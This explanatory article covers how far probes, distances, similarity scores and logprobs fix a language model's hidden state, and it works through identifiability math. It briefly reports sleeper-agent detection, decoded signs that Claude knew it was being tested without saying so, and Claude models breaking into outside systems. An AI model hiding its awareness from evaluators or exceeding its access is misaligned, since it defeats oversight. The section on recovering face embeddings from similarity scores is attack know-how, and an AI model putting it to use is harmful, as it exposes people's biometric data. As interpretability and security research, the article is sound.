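# When Probe Readouts Determine a Model's Internal State

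## What does it mean to reconstruct a model's internal state from readouts?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations. People who study models often know a hidden state only through a few measurements, such as a detector's score, the state's similarity to a reference vector, the probabilities of the next token, or a sentence another model wrote about the state. Any such measurement is called a readout. Reconstructing a hidden state means recovering it from its readouts, which is possible only if no other state could have given the same readouts.

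Outside researchers sometimes have only the readouts, because a company offers its model over the internet and returns just text and a few probabilities. Researchers inside the company have the full list of numbers that make up the model's internal state. But people can't interpret thousands of unlabelled numbers directly, so the company's researchers also reason from readouts.

### Hidden states, probes and other readouts

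Most language models are transformers, which build their hidden states layer by layer. The model first replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds two updates to the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

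h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attn, or attention, brings in information from other positions in the text, usually only earlier ones. MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. Because layers only add to the state, the state at any layer is the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

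A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. In a 40-layer model, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 of these vectors, each often containing thousands of numbers. A claim about "the model's internal state" usually concerns only one or a few of them, and its meaning depends on which ones.

The simplest instrument for reading such a vector is a linear probe. Researchers gather hidden states from texts that they have already labelled, say as positive or negative reviews, and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

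score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes out high for one label and low for the other. Moving h in any direction at right angles to w leaves the score as it was.

One score can still be very useful. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. They set w to the average hidden state over one set of short dialogues minus the average over a contrasting set. For example, the dialogues in one set answered "yes" and those in the other answered "no" when asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. In more than 99% of random pairs of a triggered and a normal prompt, the triggered prompt scored higher. Detection needs far less than reconstruction because the score only has to separate two groups of states. It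 leaves almost everything else about each state undetermined, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Other readouts narrow the state down in other ways, roughly in this order:

| Readout | Computation | States that fit one exact reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | w·h + b | A flat slice through the space |
| Distance to an anchor a (a known vector) | ‖h − a‖ | The surface of a sphere around a |
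| Cosine similarity to a | Cosine of the angle between h and a | A cone, with the length of h free |
| Token probability | Softmax of the logits | A curved surface that depends on all the logits |
| Yes/no label | Whether w·h + b is above zero | Half of the space |
| Free text | Output of a second model | Every state that yields those words |

The order is only approximate at the top, because any one exact number generally removes one degree of freedom, but no number of cosine similarities determines the length of h. The template lens, a readout of this family, measures how strongly a hidden state resembles the average state that precedes a given word. Anthropic used it in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems.

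Labels lose much more information, because scores of 0.1 and 50 both become "yes". Free text comes last because nobody can write down the set of states that would have produced a given paragraph, even though the paragraph can hold plenty of detail. The model that writes the paragraph is called a verbalizer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a verbalizer with a second network that turns the description back into a vector.

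### The vector, the text and the meaning

Reconstructing a model's internal state can mean recovering each number in the vector or recovering the input text that produced it. It can also mean finding out what the vector represents, such as a suspicion or a plan, and whether later layers use it. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute a hidden state from its text, since running the prompt again gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. The text can be recovered from the hidden state only if no two prompts produce the same one. Even with a perfect copy of a hidden state, a researcher still has to find out what it represents. Its effect also depends on the states at other positions, which attention mixes in later. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) distinguishes the activation, which he calls the vehicle,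 from its content, and reports findings only about the vehicle.

Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may work out the original prompt from the hidden state and then explain the prompt rather than what the model did with it. They cite recent studies that found this failure to be severe and widespread. The resulting description can be accurate, but it is no better as evidence about the model's processing than what a person could have guessed from reading the prompt.

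To learn what a state does, researchers have to change it. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They found a pattern for "spider" with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The readout alone would not have shown that the answer depended on the "spider" pattern.

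A readout can also make a state's role look narrower than it is. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested probes and sparse autoencoders on sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a list of features, most of them zero. Most features tracked a single concept, but changing one feature often affected several concepts.

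Theorems about distances, linear probes and measurement error concern reconstructing the state vector. Some experiments instead recover the text of a prompt from embeddings, hidden states or token probabilities. Neither kind of result shows what a state means, so a claim that a model suspected it was being tested needs separate evidence.

### When readouts fix a state

Suppose a state has three numbers, h = (x, y, z), and we have two probes. The first has weights (1, 0, 0), so it reads x. The second has weights (0, 1, 0), so it reads y. If the readouts are 2 and 5, every state of the form (2, 5, z) fits, and repeating the measurement won't narrow down z. These states form the solution set, which contains every state that would produce the same readouts. When software has to return a single vector, a common method is to pick the shortest one in the set, (2, 5, 0). Here z is 0 only because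 the method chooses the shortest vector, since neither probe measures z.

Now suppose someone has studied the states that occur in practice and found that z always equals x + y. The state must then be (2, 5, 7). If the only known fact is that every state has a squared length of 38, z is either 3 or −3, so two candidates remain. The probes are the same in each case, but the candidate set (the states considered possible before any readout) is different.

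Every claim of uniqueness depends on such a set, and the set can omit states the model reaches. If an unusual prompt drives the model to (2, 5, −40), the rule z = x + y still returns (2, 5, 7), which matches both probe readouts exactly.

Statisticians and economists call this the problem of identification. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, separate it from statistical inference: inference is about how to learn from data, identification about what the data could teach at all. Write S for the candidate set and R(h) for the full list of readouts from a state h. The state is identifiable if R is injective on S, meaning that different states always give different readouts:

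for all h and h′ in S, if R(h) = R(h′) then h = h′.

Basse and Bojinov use squaring to show that identifiability depends on the set of candidates. Both 2 and −2 have the square 4, so observing 4 identifies the number only if the candidates are restricted, for example to non-negative numbers. Observing 0 identifies the number without any restriction, just as a distance of zero to an anchor determines the whole vector. Basse and Bojinov therefore distinguish identifiability at one observed value from identifiability everywhere.

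Readouts can determine a function of the state without determining the whole state. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call a function of the unknown identifiable if it takes the same value for every value of the unknown that fits the observations. With the two probes above, x + y is 7 for any value of z, so someone who needs only that sum doesn't need another probe.

Uniqueness can also be defined more or less strictly. *The Identification Zoo*, a survey, covers more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. The definition above is strict and allows no exceptions among the candidates.

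Many theorems guarantee uniqueness only for almost all measurements. Three probes with randomly drawn weights identify a three-number state with probability one, but a set of three that contains the same probe twice does not. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves a result of this type for a related problem, identifying a network from its hidden activations on chosen inputs (which the paper calls probes). For certain smooth networks, excluding a set of measure zero, almost every choice of inputs works if there are more inputs than the width of the widest layer. With one input fewer than this minimum, the method cannot identify some networks. Trained probes are not drawn at random, so a theorem of this kind guarantees nothing about a laboratory's particular probes, which still have to be checked.

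Other readouts determine the states only up to a symmetry. If researchers know only the distances among a group of unknown states, rotating the whole group leaves every readout unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader ambiguity by comparing pairs of models. Suppose two models give the same probability to every output for every input, and their vectors span all the available dimensions. Then the final hidden states of one are an invertible linear map of the other's, f = A·f′, and the vectors that represent the output tokens change by a compensating map that keeps the probabilities the same. A can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so output probabilities alone do not determine distances or angles between hidden states. This ambiguity does not arise for someone who already has the model's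 output matrix.

Whether a leftover symmetry does harm depends on how the reconstruction is used. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats steering vectors, which researchers add to a hidden state to change behaviour, as equivalent if they differ only in length, because doubling the vector and halving the strength gives the same output. This ambiguity in length does little harm. Recovering the state only up to a general linear map is worse for interpretation because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, a single recovered feature may then be a mixture of several concepts.

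Real readouts also contain noise and rounding errors, so practitioners need uniqueness within a given error, meaning that if two candidate states have nearly the same readouts, the states must be close. Exact uniqueness does not guarantee this. For example, if we add a probe with weights (1, 0, 0.01) to the three-number state, the three scores determine z exactly, but an error of 0.1 in the new score changes the reconstructed z by 10.

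Nielsen and colleagues prove something similar for whole models. They construct pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close but whose hidden states are far from being linear maps of each other. They do this by lengthening the output vectors until both models put nearly all the probability on the same top choice, which makes the difference between their output distributions very small. They also found trained image classifiers with similarly good performance but quite dissimilar representations, so this mismatch can also occur in trained models.

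We have to judge the candidate set and the error together. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows some 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If every prompt gives a different hidden state, then one probe with random weights almost surely gives each state its own score, so in exact arithmetic that score identifies the state. But telling 10⁴⁷ scores apart takes about 47 digits, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven.

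Safety researchers already draw conclusions from decoded states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that written descriptions of Claude's hidden states showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested but didn't say so. These signs appeared 16% of the time in a test for destructive coding actions and on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic counted 234 actions in which Claude Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated. It found a decoded "this is real" signal in 44 of them and judged the evidence only weakly suggestive.

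## How many distances to known points fix an unknown vector?

Exact distances to n + 1 known points fix a vector of n numbers, provided the points don't all lie in one flat subspace (a line, a plane or their higher-dimensional equivalent). With n distances, two candidates usually remain, and with fewer, infinitely many do. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers therefore requires 4,097 distances if we know nothing else about it. Finding a point this way is called multilateration, and the known points are called anchors. With small changes, the same algebra applies to cosine similarities, satellite navigation and a series of attacks that recovered stored face data from similarity scores.

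### From spheres to linear equations

Let x be the unknown vector, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on the anchors, and dᵢ the distance from x to aᵢ. Each distance puts x on a sphere around its anchor:

‖x − aᵢ‖² = dᵢ²

Multiplying out the left side gives

‖x‖² − 2aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖² = dᵢ²

The squared length ‖x‖² makes this equation awkward, but it is the same in every equation. Subtracting the equation for a₀ from each of the others removes it:

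2(aᵢ − a₀)·x = ‖aᵢ‖² − ‖a₀‖² − dᵢ² + d₀²

We know everything on the right, so each of these equations is linear in x. The difference between two squared distances is the score of a linear probe with weights 2(aᵢ − a₀), plus a known constant.

If x = (1, 2, 2) and the anchors are (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the squared distances from x to the anchors are 9, 17, 9 and 9. Subtracting the first distance equation from the second gives 8x₁ = 16 − 17 + 9 = 8, so x₁ = 1. Subtracting it from the other two gives 8x₂ = 16 and 8x₃ = 16, so x₂ and x₃ are both 2.

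If we drop the last anchor, the equation for x₃ goes with it. We still have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the origin's equation requires 1 + 4 + x₃² = 9. That leaves x₃ = 2 or x₃ = −2. Dropping more anchors enlarges the solution set step by step:

| Anchors used | What the distances require | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| All four | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 2 | (1, 2, 2) |
| Origin and two axes | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₃² = 4 | (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2) |
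| Origin and one axis | x₁ = 1, x₂² + x₃² = 8 | A circle |
| Origin | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 9 | A sphere of radius 3 |

In general, suppose there are m anchors in general position, meaning that the differences aᵢ − a₀ are linearly independent. They give m − 1 linear equations, which leave a flat subspace of dimension n − m + 1. For m ≤ n, the remaining sphere equation cuts a sphere of dimension n − m out of that subspace, which is a circle when m = n − 1 and a pair of points when m = n. *How many sprays cover the space?* (2024) proves the geometric version and adds that the sphere lies at right angles to the flat subspace through the anchors. *An impossible utopia in distance geometry* (2021) works through the case m = n and finds two solutions with probability one. The two merge only if x lies in the subspace through the anchors.

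With n + 1 anchors, the linear equations alone determine x. *On the configurations of four spheres supporting the vertices of a tetrahedron* (2024) states this uniqueness result as a proposition. To prove it, suppose two points P and Q have the same distances to all the anchors. The linear equations then give (aᵢ − a₀)·(P − Q) = 0 for every i. The differences aᵢ − a₀ span the whole space, so P = Q. If the recovered x doesn't satisfy the unused sphere equation, at least one distance was wrong.

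For the state of 4,096 numbers, 100 exact distances still leave a sphere of dimension 3,996.

### Anchors in one flat subspace

More anchors don't help if they all lie in the same flat subspace. In the example, the first three anchors lie in the plane x₃ = 0. A fourth anchor at (4, 4, 0) has a squared distance of 17 from both (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2). Any number of additional anchors in that plane would leave the same two candidates.

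To see why, write x = p + q, where p is the point of the subspace nearest to x and q is the perpendicular step from there to x. For any anchor a in the subspace, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖p − a‖² + ‖q‖²

Distances to such anchors depend on q only through its length, so they can fix p and the length of q, but not the direction of q. If the subspace has one dimension fewer than the whole space, q can point in two directions, which gives the two mirror images. If it has k dimensions fewer, q can end anywhere on a sphere of dimension k − 1. *Euclidean distance geometry and applications* (2012), a survey, gives the example of three anchors on a line in three-dimensional space, which leave a circle of possible positions. The distances can determine the state completely only if it lies in the subspace itself, because q then has length zero.

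This could easily happen with hidden states. Researchers would naturally use the hidden states of known prompts as anchors, and a thousand prompts on one topic may produce vectors that lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions. The vectors would rarely lie in it exactly, so the mirror image's distances to the anchors would differ from the true vector's. But the differences would be so small that a small measurement error could determine which of the two fits the measured distances better.

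Other knowledge about x can replace a missing anchor. *Localization from Pseudoranges* (Boutin and Kemper, 2026) gives the example of a phone that needs its distances to four cell towers to find its position in three dimensions. If the phone is on the Earth's surface, three towers are enough, because the centre of the Earth acts as a fourth anchor at a known distance. The centre must not lie in the plane of the towers, or the phone's reflection in that plane would fit the distances equally well. Similarly, the length of a hidden state is its distance to the origin, so if the length is known, the origin acts as an extra anchor. Many transformers rescale the state to a fixed length before each update, so this distance is already known for the rescaled vector.

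### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares only directions. Write u = x/‖x‖ for the direction of x and scale every anchor to length 1. The similarity to anchor i is then

cᵢ = aᵢ·u

This equation is already linear, so we don't need to subtract anything. If n anchors point in linearly independent directions, their similarities fix u exactly, but not the length of x.

The similarities to n − 1 independent anchors leave a line of possible vectors. Because u has length 1, it must also lie on the unit sphere, which a line meets in at most two points. For x = (1, 2, 2), the direction is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Its similarities to the first two axes are 1/3 and 2/3, so its third coordinate must be 2/3 or −2/3. The similarity to a third independent anchor determines the sign. With m independent anchors, where m is less than n, the possible directions generally form a sphere of dimension n − m − 1.

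When every vector has length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A system that stores only unit vectors therefore provides the same information whether it returns squared distances or cosine similarities.

### An unknown common offset

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive, but it times them with its own imperfect clock. Every distance it computes is off by the same unknown amount b:

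tᵢ = ‖x − aᵢ‖ + b

Engineers call these readings pseudoranges. Moving b to the other side, squaring, and subtracting the equation for a₀ removes both ‖x‖² and b²:

2(aᵢ − a₀)·x − 2(tᵢ − t₀)b = ‖aᵢ‖² − ‖a₀‖² − tᵢ² + t₀²

There are now n + 1 unknowns, so the linear equations usually determine all the unknowns only when there are at least n + 2 anchors. With n + 1 anchors, the solutions to the linear equations typically form a line, and at most two points on that line satisfy the one unused quadratic equation.

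Suppose the four distances in the example (3, √17, 3 and 3) all contain the same unknown offset. The squared equations then have two solutions, (1, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 2). The distances from (3, 2, 2) are √17, 3, √17 and √17, so the differences between them have the same sizes as in the example but opposite signs. This second solution appears because squaring removes the sign, and checking it against the original readings rules it out.

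For other layouts both solutions are genuine, and extra anchors may not help. The simplest case is a line with anchors at 4, 7 and 9. The distances to them are 4, 7 and 9 from the point 0, and 3, 6 and 8 from the point 1. Each pair of distances differs by 1, so an offset of 1 accounts for the difference, however many anchors lie to the right of both points.

In higher dimensions, the counterpart of "all on one side" is one sheet of a hyperboloid, the surface of points whose distances to two fixed points, the foci, differ by a given amount. If every anchor lies on such a sheet and the true position is one focus, the other focus fits equally well with a different offset. Boutin and Kemper (2023), in *Global Positioning*, prove that the position can be non-unique for any number of satellites, even when the satellites don't all lie in one plane. They give a three-dimensional example with five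 satellites, no four in one plane, and two possible positions. Exact distances to four of those satellites would be enough to fix the position.

According to *Tangent Spheres and Integer Distances* (2026), more than two positions can fit the measurements only if the landmarks lie in one plane. The paper also constructs five landmarks for which infinitely many positions fit. Boutin and Kemper show that with too few landmarks, the possible positions form a curved surface or a curve, such as an ellipsoid or a hyperbola, and that extra knowledge can narrow them down very effectively. If three microphones on flat ground record a gunshot at different times, the curve of possible sources crosses the ground at right angles, so knowing that the shot came from near ground level fixes its location accurately.

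Language models also produce readings with a shared offset, because each token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for all tokens.

### Unknown anchors and other coordinate systems

So far the anchors' own coordinates have been known. Suppose instead that we know only the distances between all the points. A technique called multidimensional scaling can build an arrangement with exactly those distances. It converts the table of squared distances D into a table of dot products,

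B = −½ J D J

where J subtracts the averages of the rows and columns, and then factorises B to get coordinates. As Ouyang, Kong and Qi (2025), in *Landmark MDS Revisited for Sensor Network Localization with Anchors*, explain, these coordinates belong to a new system, which may be rotated, reflected or shifted relative to the original. Returning to the original system takes points whose original coordinates are known, from which one can compute the rotation and shift. If n + 1 of them are in general position, the map back is unique, but with n a reflection remains possible.

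Some researchers want this ambiguity, because two neural networks trained separately on the same task usually give the same input quite different vectors, even when the vectors are arranged in much the same way. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) replaces each vector with a list of its cosine similarities to a set of anchors. The anchors are the vectors the network produces for a chosen set of inputs, and both networks use the same inputs. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a network's whole space leaves the list unchanged, so two networks that differ only in these ways produce the same list for the same input.

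Whether we can recover a vector from its similarities to a set of anchors depends on the similarity measure and the number of anchors. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino et al., 2024) notes that cosine similarity has no exact inverse because it keeps only angles, whereas Euclidean distance has one if there are more anchors than dimensions. For Euclidean distance, the anchors must also be in general position. With cosine similarity, n linearly independent anchors in n dimensions still fix the vector's direction exactly, so only its length is lost.

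*Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) uses an inverse of this kind to translate between networks. It multiplies the list of similarities computed in one network by the inverse of the other network's matrix of anchor vectors, which gives a vector in the second network's coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes decoding a single list into several networks' coordinates. The same list thus corresponds to a different vector in each network, and a translated vector is right only if the two networks give nearly equal similarities. Researchers have to test this on each pair of networks, because the number of anchors doesn't establish it.

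### Discrete spaces

The number of distances needed changes when x can only be one of a limited number of points. In a network of nodes and links, the distance between two nodes is the smallest number of links between them. Tillquist, Frongillo and Lladser (2019), in *Metric Dimension*, define a network's metric dimension as the smallest number of landmark nodes needed to give every node a different list of distances to the landmarks. This means that for any two nodes, at least one landmark is nearer to one than to the other.

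The number of landmarks needed to identify every node depends on how the nodes are connected. A chain needs one landmark (its metric dimension is 1), since every node is at a different distance from a landmark at one end. A ring needs two. If k nodes are all linked directly to one another, k − 1 of them must be landmarks, because any two nodes that aren't landmarks are both at distance 1 from every landmark.

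Sequences of symbols form such a network if we link any two that differ in one position. For strings of two binary digits, the landmarks 00 and 01 are enough:

| String | Distance to 00 | Distance to 01 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 |

*Low-dimensional representation of genomic sequences* (Lladser, 2020) uses this method to turn genetic sequences into short lists of numbers. The survey *Getting the Lay of the Land in Discrete Space* (2021) also mentions guiding robots and tracking a disease as it spreads between cities.

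*Multiset resolvability parameters in graphs* (2026) traces the idea to a 1953 work on general metric spaces. It also surveys a harder version in which we know the distances but not which landmark each one belongs to. In that version, the landmarks above cannot distinguish 00 from 01, or 10 from 11.

If no two nodes in a graph are more than D steps apart, distances to k landmarks can distinguish at most Dᵏ + k nodes, because each distance is a whole number. Exact Euclidean distances have no such limit. If we can measure enough digits, the distance to a single randomly placed anchor almost surely separates any finite set of vectors, as does the score of one random probe.

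### Recovering faces from similarity scores

Attacks on face recognition use these counts. A face-recognition system turns each photo into a vector (an embedding) and accepts two photos as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Some systems also display the similarity score, even when they reject someone. Each score is a readout of the stored embedding, and the anchor is the embedding of the submitted photo.

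The idea had already appeared in work on private search. Riazi, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search with Untrusted Server on Large-Scale Datasets*, considered services that hide users' profiles by storing them as strings of bits. The share of matching bits between two strings gives an estimate of the distance between the profiles, so an attacker can locate a real profile from its estimated distances to a few invented ones.

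Tan and Zhou (2019), in *Do Not Return Similarity*, applied this to faces. They found a self-service machine at a Chinese entry and exit bureau that showed the similarity score on its screen. In their attack, the attacker claims to be the victim, presents many different faces and writes down the scores. The attacker then computes the embeddings of those faces, solves the equations for the victim's embedding and uses a neural network to generate a photo from it. Tan and Zhou trained this network on about 12,000 photos and tested it on 384 others. They counted a success when the 512-number version of Facenet, a face-recognition model, classified the generated and original photos as the same person.

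| Model that made the embeddings | Numbers per embedding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facenet, older version | 128 | 93.75% |
| Facenet, newer version | 512 | 92.19% |
| Network trained by Tan and Zhou | 1,792 | 62.76% |
| Clarifai, an online service | 1,024 | 58.00% |

The abstract gives the highest rate as 93.65%, but 360 of the 384 test photos is exactly 93.75%. Recovering the embeddings from exact distances caused no measurable error, so the differences between models come from the photo generator.

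An attacker who has n Euclidean distances from known anchors to an embedding of n numbers may still be left with two candidates, because Tan and Zhou's derivation ends in a quadratic equation with up to two roots. Their statement that the embedding is then "definitely leaked" is therefore slightly too strong. An attacker can try both candidates, but a researcher who wants to know which state a model was in needs one more anchor or some other fact. In Tan and Zhou's case, the extra fact is the embedding's length, which Facenet scales to 1. For cosine similarity, their claim is correct about the embedding's direction if the anchors are linearly independent.

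Tan and Zhou also found that far fewer distances can be enough in practice. With more than 53 distances, their average error in recovering a 128-number Facenet embedding fell below 0.1. For comparison, two photos count as different people only when their embeddings are at least about 1.2 apart. Face embeddings vary mostly along a few dozen directions, so realistic candidates occupy only a small part of the whole space. Extra distances helped only when they were accurate. When Tan and Zhou solved for an embedding in one model using distances from another, the error was lowest at 33 distances and then rose, because each further distance added more noise than information.

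A later attack, described in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024), needed 100 scores per victim, whereas earlier trial-and-error attacks had needed more than 50,000. The scores compared the victim's face with a fixed set of faces whose embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another. The reconstructed faces matched the victim more than 20% of the time in Amazon's face-comparison service and more than 96% of the time in the open-source system CosFace.

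Encrypting the stored embeddings doesn't prevent the attack if the system still reveals the scores. In *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, Bassit, Hahn and colleagues (2025) recovered 512-number embeddings of length 1 using computer-generated faces as anchors. They say that at least 512 scores give a unique solution and fewer give infinitely many, but for vectors of length 1, 511 independent scores leave at most two. With 400 exact scores, the vectors that fit form a sphere of dimension 111, yet the system accepted the recovered embeddings as often as genuine ones. Rounding the scores made the attack harder. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time with 400 rounded scores and about 91% with 4,000.

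An accepted embedding can be far from the true one. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) measured how far, again with 100 scores per victim. With exact scores and a perfect photo generator, the recovered embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 to the true ones. Choosing anchors along the directions in which face embeddings vary most raised this to 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. More than 97% of the recovered embeddings then passed a threshold meant to accept one stranger in a million. The full attack, with real scores and a real generator, succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition 92.8% of the time at the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

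## How much of a hidden state do linear probes and output probabilities fix?

Each linearly independent probe score fixes one dimension of a hidden state. Fifty such probes on a state of 4,096 numbers leave 4,046 dimensions undetermined, so a nearly opposite state can have the same 50 scores. The scores can still completely answer some questions about the state, and we can identify those questions with a simple rule.

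Output probabilities fix much more of a hidden state than linear probes do. A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, and 4,097 of these probabilities normally fix the whole vector from which the model computed them.

### Row space and null space

Suppose we have k probes with weights w₁, …, wₖ, and h has d numbers. After we subtract the known offsets, the scores are yᵢ = wᵢ·h. Stacking the weights as the rows of a matrix W turns all k equations into one:

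y = Wh

The rank r of W is the number of linearly independent rows. Adding a probe whose weights are a weighted sum of the others', such as a duplicate, doesn't raise the rank. All the weighted sums of the probe vectors form the row space, which has r dimensions. The null space contains every direction n with Wn = 0 and has d − r dimensions.

Every vector in the row space is orthogonal to every vector in the null space, so each state splits in exactly one way into h = p + q, with p in the row space and q in the null space. Since Wq = 0, the scores depend only on p. They determine p exactly but don't constrain q, so the solution set consists of p plus any vector in the null space.

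The shortest of these states is p itself, because any null-space part would only add length. If the rows of W are independent, the formula for this minimum-norm reconstruction is

p = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹y

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2, 2) and two linear probes have weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their scores are 3 and 4. Moving the state along (1, −1, 1) changes neither score, so every state of the form (1 + t, 2 − t, 2 + t) gives the same scores. The shortest of these is (2/3, 7/3, 5/3), which differs from the true state in all three coordinates.

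### Which questions the scores settle

In this example, the scores don't determine the first or third coordinate, but they do determine the first minus the third, because that difference is −1 for every t. In general, the scores determine a quantity c·h exactly when c lies in the row space.

To prove it, suppose first that c is in the row space, so that c = a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ. Then c·h = a₁y₁ + … + aₖyₖ, and we can compute it from the scores. Now suppose that c is not in the row space. It then has a null-space part n that isn't zero. The state h + tn has the same scores as h for every t, but

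c·(h + tn) = c·h + t‖n‖²

and this takes every possible value as t varies. If any vector could be the state, the scores don't even narrow c·h down.

Suppose a laboratory has stored 50 probe scores for each of last year's conversations but not the hidden states, and it now trains a new probe on the same layer. If the new probe's weights are a weighted sum of the old probes' weights, the laboratory can calculate the new probe's scores for last year's conversations from the stored scores. Otherwise it has to run the conversations again. It can check which case applies using only the probe weights.

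Most new probes will lie partly in the row space. If we know the length of h, we can still bound the error. We know the length of p from the scores, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of q, and the unknown part of c·h is at most ‖n‖·‖q‖ in absolute value.

### Fifty probes on a state of 4,096 numbers

Suppose a hidden state has d = 4,096 dimensions and is read by 50 orthonormal probes, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the state has no preferred direction, each dimension holds an equal share of the squared length on average, so the probes capture 50/4,096 of it, or about 1.2%. The minimum-norm reconstruction, which is the shortest vector that matches the probe readouts, then has about 11% of the true length and points about 84 degrees away from the true state.

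We can build a second state with the same scores by reversing the part the probes don't measure:

h = p + q

h′ = p − q

Both states have the same length and the same 50 scores. The cosine between them is (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)/‖h‖², which is 0.012 − 0.988, or about −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions.

| Orthonormal probes | Share of squared length captured | Cosine of shortest reconstruction with h | Cosine of h′ with h |
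|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.11 | −0.98 |
| 500 | 12% | 0.35 | −0.76 |
| 2,048 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

There may be no real prompt that produces h′, so a narrower candidate set may rule it out. Real states also vary more along some directions than others, and researchers train probes along directions in which states differ, so real probes may capture far more than 1.2%. Anyone with access to the states can measure the share directly.

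In the same setting, suppose a new probe of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with the row space of the 50 old ones. The limit from the previous section allows an error of up to 43% of the length of h. A typical score for a state with no preferred direction is only about 1.6% of that length, so the limit guarantees almost nothing about the new score for any particular state. On average across such states, however, the old scores account for 81% of the variance in the new one, so they predict it well for most of them.

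### Probabilities and labels from a probe

Many probes report a probability instead of a raw score. The usual formula is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, and we can reverse it:

s = log(p/(1 − p))

An exact probability therefore fixes as much of the state as the score does. Calibration adjusts a probe's probabilities so that predictions reported at 80% are right about 80% of the time. A calibrated probability still fixes as much as the score if the calibration formula is known and gives different scores different probabilities. Some calibration methods instead group scores into bins and give every score in a bin the same probability, so the exact score can't be recovered.

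Rounding a probability loses the most information about the score when the probability is near 0 or 1. A displayed probability of 0.50 means the score is between −0.02 and 0.02, while 0.99 means it is between 4.2 and 5.3, and 1.00 means only that it is above 5.3.

A yes/no label narrows the state only to a half-space, the set of states on one side of a flat boundary. Fifty labels from independent probes divide the space into 2⁵⁰ regions, but every region still has all 4,096 dimensions and extends to infinity. Labels also determine less about other probes than scores do. Scores are enough whenever the other probe's weights are a weighted sum of the original probes' weights. If several probes without offsets all give a yes label, we can be sure that another probe would too only when that weighted sum has no negative coefficients.

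### From logprobs back to the final state

At the last layer, the model itself applies a set of linear probes, one for each token. Let h now be the final normalised state, the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix), and let w_v be the row of that matrix for token v. The logit of v is w_v·h, and the softmax gives

log p_v = w_v·h − log Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Log-probabilities of this kind are often called logprobs. The shared offset log Z is like a satellite receiver's clock error, but it is easier to remove because nothing has to be squared. We subtract the logprob of a reference token, numbered 0:

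log p_v − log p₀ = (w_v − w₀)·h

The difference between the logprobs of token v and a reference token 0 is the exact score of a linear probe on the hidden state h with weights w_v − w₀. If h has d dimensions, the logprobs of d + 1 tokens give us d such scores. If the d weight vectors are linearly independent and we know the output matrix, these scores determine h.

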